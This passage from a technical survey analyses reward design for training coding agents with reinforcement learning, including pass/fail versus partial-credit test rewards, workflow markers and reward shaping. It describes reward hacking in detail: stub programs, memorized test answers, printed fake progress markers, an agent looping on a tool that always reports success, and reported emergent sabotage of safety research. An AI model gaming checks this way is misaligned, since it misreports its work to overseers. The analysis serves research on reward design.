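This scale can teach a model to write code that parses, and then code that runs. Suppose a GRPO group contains two programs that do not parse, three that crash and three that run but fail a test. Their advantages are −1.52, −0.05 and +1.06 respectively, so the update favours the programs that run, although none is correct.

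All programs at the same level get the same reward. A program that passes 20 of 21 tests gets −0.3, the same as one that passes none. A program that crashes on its first import gets −0.6, and so does one that crashes on its last line. Once every program in a group runs but fails at least one test, all the advantages are zero again.

CodeRL predates GRPO, but its method has the same flat region. It subtracts the reward of a baseline program, which the model writes by choosing the most likely token at every step, from the reward of each sampled program. If the baseline crashes and a sampled program runs but gives wrong answers, the difference is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, which makes the sampled program more likely. If both run but give wrong answers, the difference is zero. Removing the baseline reduced performance the most, because the update then penalized every incorrect program, including those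 better than the model's usual output.

Le and colleagues first trained CodeT5 on correct solutions for up to ten epochs (passes through the data). During reinforcement learning, they kept training it on those solutions, with the same weight as the reward-based updates. The final system solved 2.69% of the APPS test problems in one attempt, the best result at the time. Because the model also learned from correct solutions, this result does not show that the rewards alone could have overcome the cold start.

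*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reuses the four values. For problems without tests, it gives +1 to any program that compiles and −1 to the rest, so a program that does nothing can earn the maximum. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) splits the early levels into separate rewards for code that a script can extract from the response, code that parses and code that passes a static checker (a tool that looks for defects without running the program). The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on test results wherever tests exist and using other signals only to make it less sparse.

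### Counting the tests passed

The flat region between failing every test and failing one disappears if the reward is the fraction of tests passed:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests, and $p_j$ is 1 if the program passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this reward and the all-or-nothing reward as the usual ways to score unit tests.

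The fraction of tests passed depends heavily on which tests the problem has. Suppose the task is to count the pairs of numbers in a list that add up to a target, and the right answer is 0 in seven of the ten tests because the list is empty, has only one number or contains no matching pair. A stub (a placeholder program) that always returns 0 would earn a reward of 0.7.

Suppose another program counts pairs correctly but crashes on lists with fewer than two numbers, which appear in four of the seven easy tests. It earns 0.6, less than the stub, although adding one line would make it pass every test. In a GRPO group with seven stubs and this one program, each stub has an advantage of +0.38 and the nearly correct program has −2.65. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the model would learn nothing from this group, so it would not learn to write stubs either.

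A complete solution still earns the most, at 1.0. But if the model can always earn 0.7 with a stub, and its serious attempts either pass everything or crash, those attempts must succeed more than 70% of the time to earn more on average. With an all-or-nothing reward, a serious attempt with any chance of success earns more on average than the stub.

Real test suites also contain many easy tests. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this for Qwen3-8B on TACO, a set of competition problems. Before training, 53% of the problems had test suites in which more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed them. A stub would not necessarily pass these tests, since the model's programs may have been serious attempts, but the model often gets most of its score from things it can already do.

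### DeepCoder's objection

In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model for competition programming, with an all-or-nothing reward. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, they did this to stop the model from learning tricks such as printing memorized answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. If the model has memorized the answers to two of a problem's 15 tests, printing them earns 0.13 when the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and nothing under DeepCoder's reward.

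With an all-or-nothing reward, one faulty test can reduce a correct program's reward to 0. Luo and colleagues found that flawed or missing tests in popular datasets gave misleading rewards and destabilized training, so they kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests. For problems with many tests, they used only the 15 hardest, according to The Decoder's *Deepcoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint*.

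DeepCoder could also rely on a sparse reward because its starting model already solved 53% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems. Training raised this to 60.6%. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the model's documentation, reports that the developers filtered some of the training problems by difficulty beforehand. The project's objection to partial credit therefore comes from training a model that had already mostly overcome the cold-start problem.

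Mistral AI compared the fractional and binary rewards while developing its Magistral reasoning models. In a 250-step run with a 24-billion-parameter model, the fractional reward made training faster and cut discarded data to a third, but the resulting model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. Mistral suggests that partial credit may reward incorrect solutions and be more sensitive to minor differences between programs. It kept the binary reward because of the lower score, although the gap is small and comes from one comparison.

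Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B, which had up to four attempts per problem and saw the results of each. With a binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups had identical rewards and gave no signal. Fractional rewards made such groups much rarer, but on their own they lowered scores on most of the harder benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Reward | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
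|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 60.91 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Fraction of tests only | 59.45 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Modified binary reward | 61.58 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Modified binary plus fraction | 61.23 | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| Modified binary plus reweighted tests | 62.52 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

The modified binary reward is larger for solving a problem in fewer attempts, and Wang and colleagues do not divide its advantages by the standard deviation. Adding the plain fraction of tests passed to this reward improved results on two of the three benchmarks. The harm from partial credit therefore seems to depend on whether there is also a separate reward for complete success.

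The last row uses weights that reduce the influence of easy tests. If $\rho_j$ is the share of programs that pass test $j$, the weight is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

where $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is approximately the number of tests with a similar pass rate, $\alpha$ sets how strongly the reward favours hard tests, and $\delta$ is a small constant. In the pair-counting task, suppose 95% of programs pass each of the seven easy tests and 5% pass each of the other three. Dividing by $\hat N$ gives the two clusters equal total weight, which reduces the stub's share of the maximum reward from 70% to 50%. With $\alpha = 1$, the numerator reduces it further, to 29%.

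Wang and colleagues argue that easy tests dominate because their number raises the group average, so a program beats the average mainly by passing more easy tests. This is only partly right. Before any division, the advantage of program $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,(p_{ij} - \rho_j)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is 1 if the program passes test $j$. A test that every program passes cancels out, however many such tests there are. With equal weights, passing a test that 95% of programs pass adds only 0.05, while passing one that 5% pass adds 0.95. Easy tests do the most damage when one small mistake makes a program fail several at once, as in the pair-counting program that crashes on short lists.

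Under this formula, reweighting cannot help with a hard test until some program in the group passes it. If none does, $p_{ij}$ and $\rho_j$ are both zero, and the test contributes nothing whatever its weight.

### Partial credit first, then pass/fail

The best evidence for partial credit comes from problems that the starting model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DELTA to test whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve such problems. DELTA contains families of similar programming problems that a generator can produce in large numbers.

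Sun and colleagues' main experiment uses Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the factory must accept or reject the tape according to a rule. The factory can only remove colours from the front of the tape, add colours to the end and send the robot along different routes. They invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so that the model could not have seen solutions in earlier training. In HAS, the family of puzzles they studied most, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

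Sun and colleagues used 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. They trained it with GRPO, using 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and compared three reward schedules.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing throughout | No progress |
| Fraction of tests throughout | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
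| Fraction first, then all-or-nothing | Below 1% full passes for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The all-or-nothing run failed because no program earned a reward. The fractional reward gave the model something to learn from, but the model never went from passing some tests to solving the puzzles. One plausible reason is that simple factories already score well. A factory that sends every robot straight to the exit passes every test in which the robot should be accepted. If half of the tests are like this, the factory earns 0.5, and a partly correct pattern detector may earn less.

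The first phase only needed to produce a model that sometimes solved a puzzle. Each step has 768 rollouts, so if one program in 10,000 passed every test, there would be about one success every 13 steps. Under an all-or-nothing reward, nothing would compete with these rare successes, because groups without a success have no effect on the update. Under the fractional reward, the update would also favour the best partial solutions in all the other groups.

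Sun and colleagues call the long plateau and sudden jump "grokking", a term for when a neural network suddenly generalizes long after memorizing its training data. They saw the same plateau and jump with Nemotron-14B on HAS, with Qwen3-4B on a family of puzzles with more complex patterns, and with Qwen3-4B when they trained it to write simulations of bouncing balls. The bouncing-ball run used an all-or-nothing reward from the start, which worked because the model could already solve some of the easier simulations.

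A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 graphics processors, and someone who saw almost no successes during the 450-step plateau could easily have stopped it. The jump may also depend on how similar the problems are. All the HAS puzzles require a way of detecting a pattern, so a method that works on one puzzle can help with hundreds of others. Unrelated problems offer less of this transfer.

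Partial credit did not work on every family. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the fraction of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off. The model never solved a problem, so switching to the all-or-nothing reward would not have helped.

The closer comparison for the pizza task is the family with more complex patterns, where the starting model occasionally succeeded. In that family, 100 steps with the fractional reward made later training faster and steadier. Without those steps, the model still improved, but slowly and with some setbacks. This suggests that partial credit can be useful even when training would eventually work without it.

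Yang and colleagues' reward also switches from the markers to the task score, but it does so separately for each group, once the group contains a valid submission. DELTA changes the reward for all problems at the same step, including those the model has not yet solved.

### Rewards in recent coding agents

Developers of coding agents in 2025 and 2026 used both kinds of reward, mostly on models that were already well past a cold start. The scores in the table are from different benchmarks, so only the before and after scores within each row are comparable.

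| Agent | Reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (2025) | Binary | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% |
| SWE-2 (2026) | Binary, minus cost | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| T1 (2026) | Number of checks passed | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 64.0% |

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), from the team behind DeepCoder, describes an agent built from Qwen3-32B that fixes bugs in software repositories. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its changes pass a selected set of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. If every training problem were as hard for the model as the average benchmark problem, all eight attempts at a problem would fail in only 12% of cases. This binary reward worked with one training dataset, but the developers saw limited improvement when they trained the same starting model on two others, where all the attempts at a problem often failed.

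The starting model can also be very strong. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports training Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding. The reward is

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the cost of the rollout, and $\lambda_e$ sets the penalty for each level of effort that users can choose. This formula would be risky in a cold start. In an all-fail group, cost is the only difference between rewards, so the cheapest failure has the highest advantage and the model learns to give up sooner.

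Microsoft's ThinkingBox applies a binary reward to business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking. After a rollout, it compares the system's records with the required end state. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a case where company policy required a manager's approval for a room change. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. These rollouts updated the room, issued a refund and closed the support ticket, so a reward for completed steps could have given them a lot of credit even though they broke the rule.

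The model already solved about half of the benchmark's tasks before training. Training it for 50 steps on other tasks with a binary reward made it more reliable, raising the number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts from 38 to 107 out of 507.

The developers also chose training tasks to suit the model. They ran it on candidate tasks and estimated its success rate on each, according to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the technical paper on ThinkingBox. With $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimate is a probability distribution with a mean of $(k + 0.5)/(n + 1)$, so a task with no successes in eight attempts gets an estimate of 5.6% instead of zero. For the 27-billion-parameter model, they also used GPT-5.4 to check whether tasks were solvable.

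*T1*, Tencent's 122-billion-parameter terminal agent, is the clearest case of partial credit. Its reward depends on the number of checks passed, not the fraction, so tasks with more checks offer a larger possible reward. On the count alone, passing 5 of 40 checks earns as much as passing every check on a task with only 5. Training uses PPO with one rollout per task.

T1's starting model succeeded about as often as those of the projects that used a binary reward, so a high initial success rate does not determine which reward developers choose. T1's developers chose partial credit because a batch of rollouts takes hundreds of hours of sandbox time, and a binary reward provides only one bit of information per rollout. Their first attempt used a binary reward and never did better than their supervised model. But it also used different tasks, so comparing it with the later work does not isolate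 the effect of the reward.

Partial credit also made the quality of the checks more important. An automated review of 15,000 candidate tasks for T1 accepted 5,902 on its first pass, rated 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. The biggest factor in the review was whether the checks matched the instructions, because an agent could otherwise lose reward for not meeting a requirement that the instructions left out. The developers then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks and reviewed them again.

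### Tests and workflow markers

CodeRL gives −0.6 to any program that crashes and −0.3 to any that runs but gives wrong answers. Workflow markers distinguish between programs that crash at different points, while the fraction of tests passed distinguishes between programs that run but give wrong answers.

This makes the fraction of tests passed a poor remedy for the cold start on the pizza task. Most of the early programs seem to crash before they produce any predictions, so they would fail every test of the output. Tests could check that submission.csv exists, has the right columns, contains every request and gives only probabilities between 0 and 1. These tests would help with errors near the end of a program, including the wrong column name that Yang and colleagues' markers miss. But a program that crashes during training would score 0, the same as one that cannot find the data.

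In competition programming, a capable model usually fails by writing a program that runs but gives some wrong answers. Markers would help little there, because correct and incorrect programs may go through the same steps. Problems also often have no fixed list of steps. One solution may sort the input while another uses a table, and a marker for sorting would favour the first even if both are correct.

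Rewards for passing tests allow any method, but they rest on the assumption that a program that passes more tests is closer to a solution. The pair-counting stub passes seven of ten tests but is no closer to a solution than an empty program. Rewards for markers rest on the assumption that a good program follows the expected workflow. This is reasonable when the prompt asks for a trained model, but a failed program gets less credit if it uses another sensible method, such as ranking pizza requests by a hand-written rule.

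Each reward can also mislead when the program does exactly what the reward checks for. A marker can appear even if the program has read the wrong file. A test checks the answer itself, but only for one input, and a program can get that answer by luck or by memorizing it.

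## How partial-progress rewards distort what the agent learns

Rewards for workflow markers and passed tests are forms of reward shaping, which adds rewards beyond the true objective to speed up learning. Shaping can also change what the agent learns to do. One form provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it cannot distinguish one failed program from another. Yang and colleagues' marker reward has a weaker safeguard, which is that valid submissions normally receive more reward than any failure. The best programs still get the highest reward, but training can settle on worse ones.

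### Potential-based shaping

The classic failure of shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not punished for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

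*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture by Klassen (2016), reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at one end. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, the agent gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back. It therefore gains 1 point each time it steps forward and then back, so it can always increase its total by doing this once more before going to the goal.

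The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step the agent must wait for it. In Klassen's example, the potentials of the four positions before the goal are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, because the agent loses the 3 it gained. Going forward and back earns a total of −2, the same as without shaping.

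The same cancellation happens on any path. Without discounting, the extra rewards on a path of three moves are

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With discounting and $T$ moves, the sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

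The last term depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same whatever the agent does. The other term shrinks to zero if the path never ends, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

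The guarantee applies to total shaping rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual moves around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. For example, if a state has a potential of −10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, an agent that stays there earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step. Over an endless future, these discounted rewards add up to 10, the same total that an agent collects if it leaves at once.

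Potential-based shaping needs an extra condition when episodes end. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that stopping after a fixed number of steps leaves the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ in the total reward, so the agent gains by finishing in a state with a high potential, even if it has achieved nothing. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. The usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

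### Why the theorem does not cover workflow markers

Ng and colleagues also built potentials for tasks with subgoals, which resemble workflow markers. One test was a grid in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals completed and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. It rises by a fifth of $t$ each time the agent picks up a flag.

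The equivalent for markers would be $\Phi = 0.1\,m$, where $m$ is the number of markers printed so far. But an agent that writes one program makes only one move, from the prompt to the result. The potential is 0 at the start and $0.1\,m$ at the end, so without discounting, a failed program earns an extra reward of $0.1\,m$, which equals the marker reward. The marker reward is therefore the leftover term that the theorem requires to be zero.

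Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee but remove the benefit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that all finite runs that miss the goal would then have the same total reward. Every program in an all-fail group would therefore receive −10 again. The paper's method keeps non-zero final potentials, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. Markers involve the same tradeoff.

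Rewarding each marker as it appears and taking the reward back at the crash would not help either. With the PPO settings that Yang and colleagues used, this would change the total future reward from any state $s_t$ by $-\Phi(s_t)$. A critic that had learned this would change its prediction by the same amount, so the advantages would stay the same.

The marker reward therefore depends on how it ranks valid and invalid programs. If some program is always valid and has the best achievable score, no failed program can score higher, so markers cannot change the optimum. If even the best program sometimes fails, markers can change the optimum slightly. They add at most 0.7 per failure, so a program that fails 1% of the time gains at most 0.007 on average. This could reverse the ranking of two methods whose expected rewards differ by less than that.

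The effect is much larger when nearly every program fails. Suppose 1% of programs are valid and score 0.6, and the failed ones each print two markers. If every failed program printed one more marker, the average reward would rise by about 0.099. Doubling the share of valid programs to 2% would raise it by about 0.104. At that stage, the agent gains about as much reward by running one step further before crashing as by doubling its success rate.

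Even a reward that ranks the best outcome correctly can lead training elsewhere. Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to make slide presentations with 14 tools, in at most 35 turns. The reward they describe for each turn is

$$r = (Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}) + r_{\text{action}}$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the slides so far. The second term is 0.01 for a successful tool call, 0.1 for successfully finishing the presentation and −0.02 for a failed call. They describe the formula as potential-based shaping that preserves the optimal policy. The change in quality has that form, but the bonus for successful calls does not, because no later turn takes it back.

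After 200 training steps, the agent completed 46 of 48 test presentations with an average quality of 0.724. After 1,000 steps, it called a tool named review_deck on all 35 turns and made no slides. This tool reports success whatever state the slides are in, so the agent earned a reward of 0.01 per turn, or 0.35 in total. The average training reward had risen from about −0.95 to about −0.1 along the way, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the agent was improving.

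By the formula, a finished presentation of the earlier quality would have earned about 1, nearly three times as much as the loop. But the loop was easy to reach and carried no risk, while a failed call earned −1 in the training runs. Kumar and Arunachalam also blame the lack of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and their groups of only two rollouts. In a group of two, the better rollout has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference in reward, so a bonus of 0.01 can count as much as a good slide. Their experiment does not separate these causes.

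### Markers earned without the work

An agent that writes one program cannot circle in this way. Yang and colleagues' pattern search checks whether each phrase appears in the output, so printing "loaded data" a hundred times earns no more than printing it once. The agent can still try to print all seven phrases without doing the corresponding steps.

The frozen inserting model was meant to prevent this. Yang and colleagues report that it "largely mitigates" the problem, but they don't say how often such cheating occurs or give an example.

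The agent could earn partial credit by printing the phrases itself, because the search covers everything the program prints and the paper describes no step that removes the agent's own print statements. A program made of seven such statements would earn −9.3, the highest reward for a failure. The agent could learn the phrases from its prompt, since when it is asked to improve an earlier program, the prompt includes that program's output with the markers.

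Markers can also appear by accident. Programmers often wrap a risky step in an error handler so that the script continues if the step fails. If the agent wraps the training step this way and the inserting model puts its statement after the handler, the output will contain "trained model" even if training fails. A program could also train a classifier on two rows of data and predict two more. The inserting model would have placed its statements correctly, but the markers would not be evidence of progress.

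Yang and colleagues' second safeguard is the wide reward gap between failures and valid submissions. In GRPO, this gap helps only when a group contains a valid submission. Suppose seven genuine attempts fail, printing 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4 markers, and the eighth program just prints all seven phrases.

| Program | Advantage if all eight fail | Advantage with one valid submission |
|---|---|---|
| Seven print statements and nothing else | +2.25 | −0.24 |
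| Honest failure with four markers | +0.79 | – |
| Valid submission scoring 0.6 in its place | – | +2.64 |
| Honest failures with two markers | −0.18 | −0.38 |

In the all-fail group, the fake program earns by far the highest reward. Its presence also makes the programs with two markers less likely, although they are no worse than the other real attempts. If the agent printed the phrases every time, all its programs would earn −9.3, every advantage would be zero and learning would stop. If a group contains even one valid submission, however, the update makes the fake program less likely.

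The danger is therefore greatest for a model that almost never succeeds, which is also the model that needs markers most. There is no sign that this happened to the two pizza agents. By step 100 of the Stanford run, every program was valid, and valid programs receive no reward for markers. A safer design would check results instead of phrases, for instance by testing whether a fitted model exists when the program stops. The scorer that Hu and colleagues built for terminal agents works this way, but only because they know the correct result of every stage.

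### Rewarding a prescribed method

Five of the seven markers correspond to steps in machine learning: defining a model, training it, measuring two kinds of loss and predicting with it. Yang and colleagues wanted to encourage this method after seeing the agent on tweet-sentiment-extraction avoid machine learning and pick out phrases with a rule based on word overlap.

The grader for this task uses Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of words in two pieces of text:

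$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}$$

The numerator is the number of words the two texts share, and the denominator is the number of distinct words across both. The agent's program uses this formula to compare each word of a tweet with the whole tweet, then picks the word with the highest value.

This rule is very weak. In a tweet of eight different words, each word has a similarity of 1/8 to the tweet because they have one word in common. All the candidates tie, and Python's `max` function returns the first one, so the program that Yang and colleagues published picks the first word of every tweet. If it had also compared longer phrases, it would have picked the whole tweet every time, because the whole tweet has a similarity of 1.

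In their preprint, Yang and colleagues argue that the agent learned not to use the training data because loading it correctly is hard for small models. The program opens only the test file, which avoids several steps at which it could crash. This explanation is more convincing than their description of the case as an agent exploiting the evaluation metric. That description is too strong, because the program has no access to the correct phrases and the formula gives it no advantage.

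Whether such a rule is a hack depends on what the user asked for. A user who only wants good predictions has no reason to object to a hand-written rule that scores well on new data. But the prompt for the pizza task includes the instruction to solve the task "by training a model", and the prompt for improving earlier programs repeats it. An agent that writes a rule by hand disobeys this instruction, even if the rule makes its predictions without cheating.

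Markers are a poor way to tell an honest solution from a dishonest one. A pizza program that uses the leaked field with the giver's name would still load the data, train a classifier and make predictions, so it would print the expected markers and score close to 1. But it would be useless for new requests, where nobody knows the giver yet. A modest hand-written rule would print fewer markers but give more useful predictions.

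The markers also affect the choice of method only among programs that fail. A random forest program that crashes while saving its predictions prints five markers and earns −9.5. A hand-written rule that crashes at the same point might print three, for its imports, its data and its predictions, and earn −9.7. But a rule that runs to the end earns its task score, and even a low score is higher than the reward for any crashed random forest. If the agent finds a working rule before it finds a working model, the markers will not lead it to switch.

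The trained agent scored 0.596 on the tweet task, compared with 0.027 for the untrained model inside AIDE. The paper does not include the agent's final program for this task, so it is unclear whether the agent learned to train a model or found a better rule.

### Settling on what runs safely

The Stanford agent did train models, but it converged on nearly always training the same one, a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on TF-IDF features. These features weight each word by its frequency in a request and its rarity elsewhere. At step 100, these programs repeatedly scored 0.6289815. The Stanford report compares this with the 0.66 in Yang and colleagues' paper, but the two numbers measure different things.

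| Pizza result | Score |
|---|---|
| Stanford run, average of 16 validation programs | 0.629 |
| Yang and colleagues, best of 8 programs | 0.621 |
| Yang and colleagues, best of 64 programs | 0.663 |
| Yang and colleagues, best of 128, trained without improvement prompts | 0.643 |
| Yang and colleagues, best of 128, trained with improvement prompts | 0.663 |

A typical program from the Stanford agent scored slightly higher than the best of eight from Yang and colleagues' agent. That agent was ahead only when it could make many attempts, because its programs still varied. An agent that writes the same program every time gains nothing from a second attempt. The Stanford agent lost variety, but it may not have been worse at a single attempt.

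Several differences between the studies could explain this, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. The markers are an unlikely direct cause, because they do not affect the reward of a valid program and 90.6% of the programs in the run were valid. Within the reward, the penalty for failure is a more plausible cause, since it favours methods that almost never crash.

The Stanford agent also used a model specialised for code, GRPO instead of PPO, and a supervised warm start, which may have taught the model this template if the example solutions contained it. But none of these is necessary for the result. Yang and colleagues' own agent settled on logistic regression, scoring 0.64, in a PPO run that started from the general-purpose model, without running-time weights and with no warm start mentioned.

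Improvement prompts, which include an earlier solution to revise, probably account for part of the gap. They raised Yang and colleagues' best pizza score from 0.643 to 0.663, while the Stanford agent always got the same task prompt. Replay, which reuses the agent's earlier valid programs in later updates, did not clearly raise the Stanford agent's score.

GRPO can then keep the agent stuck on the template. Logistic regression normally gives the same predictions each time it runs on the same data, so programs that follow the template earn identical rewards. If all eight programs in a group follow it, their advantages are all zero, just as they are when all eight crash. The agent again has nothing to learn from, even though it has left the cold start and its programs now succeed.

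The same drift appears without markers or a large penalty. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose research ideas in plain language. Another language model turned each idea into code, which ran on a GPU cluster. One task was to improve a GRPO program that trains a small model on mathematics, with accuracy as the reward. The other was to improve the training of a 124-million-parameter language model within 25 minutes. Its reward was one divided by the validation loss, a measure of prediction error.

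An idea that failed to run earned 0. Si and colleagues used a single prompt per task, as in the pizza experiments, but much larger groups, with 256 ideas for the mathematics task and 128 for the language-model task. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 rounds of training on the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 rounds on the language-model task. The best reward in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend.

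On the language-model task, the proposals narrowed to two simple ideas: replacing one standard normalisation layer with another, and averaging the model's weights over the course of training. These ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end. The model's reasoning before each proposal also became shorter. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning more often failed to run, and they suspect that such ideas were more complex.

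The reward makes this drift easy to understand. The unmodified program has a loss of 3.255 and so a reward of 0.307. The best program that Claude 4.5 Opus found in a separate search had a loss of 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318. That improvement adds only 0.011, while a failure subtracts 0.307, about 27 times as much. A change this good would have to run successfully at least 96% as often as a harmless one to get a higher average reward.

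Much of the rise in the average may therefore come from fewer ideas failing to run. If every idea that ran had matched the original program, an average of 0.194 would mean 63% of ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean 80%. Si and colleagues convert the two averages into losses of 5.150 and 4.066, but failed ideas count as 0 in those averages, so the lower loss is not evidence that the ideas themselves improved.

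Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the model results from earlier rounds, rewarding longer output and penalising similar ideas. They saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped these runs early. Unlike in the pizza task, the trained model doesn't write the code, so a good idea can fail because of another model's mistake. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the plateau to markers. An average reward that counts failures already favours simple methods, and a penalty of −10 strengthens the effect.

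### The bias towards fast programs

Another preference comes from the training loop, where fast programs reach each batch more often than slow ones. It would exist under any reward.

Yang and colleagues model the bias as follows. If the agent writes program $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and the program runs for $\Delta t_x$ seconds, the number of finished copies in a period of $T$ seconds is about

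$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

Suppose the agent writes two kinds of program equally often, one taking 10 seconds and the other 100. In 1,000 seconds, the formula gives 50 finished copies of the fast program and 5 of the slow one, so the fast one has ten times as much influence on the update. Duration-weighted updates multiply each program's contribution by its running time. The fast copies then have a total weight of 50 × 10 = 500 and the slow ones 5 × 100 = 500. In general, the weighted update is

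$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)\right]$$

where $s$ is again the prompt and $a$ the response. An appendix to the paper proves that this points in the same direction, on average, as the update without the bias.

The proof assumes that programs appear in exact inverse proportion to their running times. The loop that the paper describes instead waits for the first 128 programs to finish. If it discards the rest, a program that is always too slow never enters a batch, so weighting cannot correct for its absence. If it keeps them for a later batch, slow programs arrive late but are not rare, and the weights overcorrect. The method also makes updates noisier. In the example, five slow programs determine half of the update, so one lucky or unlucky result among them can change it substantially.

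In the comparison that Yang and colleagues plot, the agent trained with the weights found methods that needed more computation, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. It scored 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the agent trained without them. Average running times still fell during training, which Yang and colleagues attribute to good programs generally being fast. The average gain of 3.85% is modest, and they do not report how much it varied between tasks. For scale, 3.85% of a score of 0.64 on the pizza task is about 0.025.

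The bias probably matters during the cold start as well. A program that crashes while importing its packages finishes almost at once and is among the first to enter a batch. A program that trains a model before crashing has more markers but arrives much later. Batches of early finishers make the agent look worse than it is and leave out some of its most useful failures. Weighting by running time counteracts this, but only if the slower failures arrive at all.

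### Whether learned hacks spread

An agent that learns to cheat on its reward might also behave worse elsewhere. Anthropic reported evidence of this in November 2025. Its researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that the grader treated as success. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage safety research and to cooperate with malicious requests, although nobody had trained it to do either. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this other misbehavior.

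These cheats made failed programs count as complete successes, so the experiment did not test partial credit. Printing a false marker earns a much smaller reward, because the program still ranks as a failure and loses its advantage once a valid submission appears. But it could still mean something similar to the model. The prompt for the pizza task requires a trained model, so a program that prints "trained model" without training one breaks an instruction and misreports what it did.

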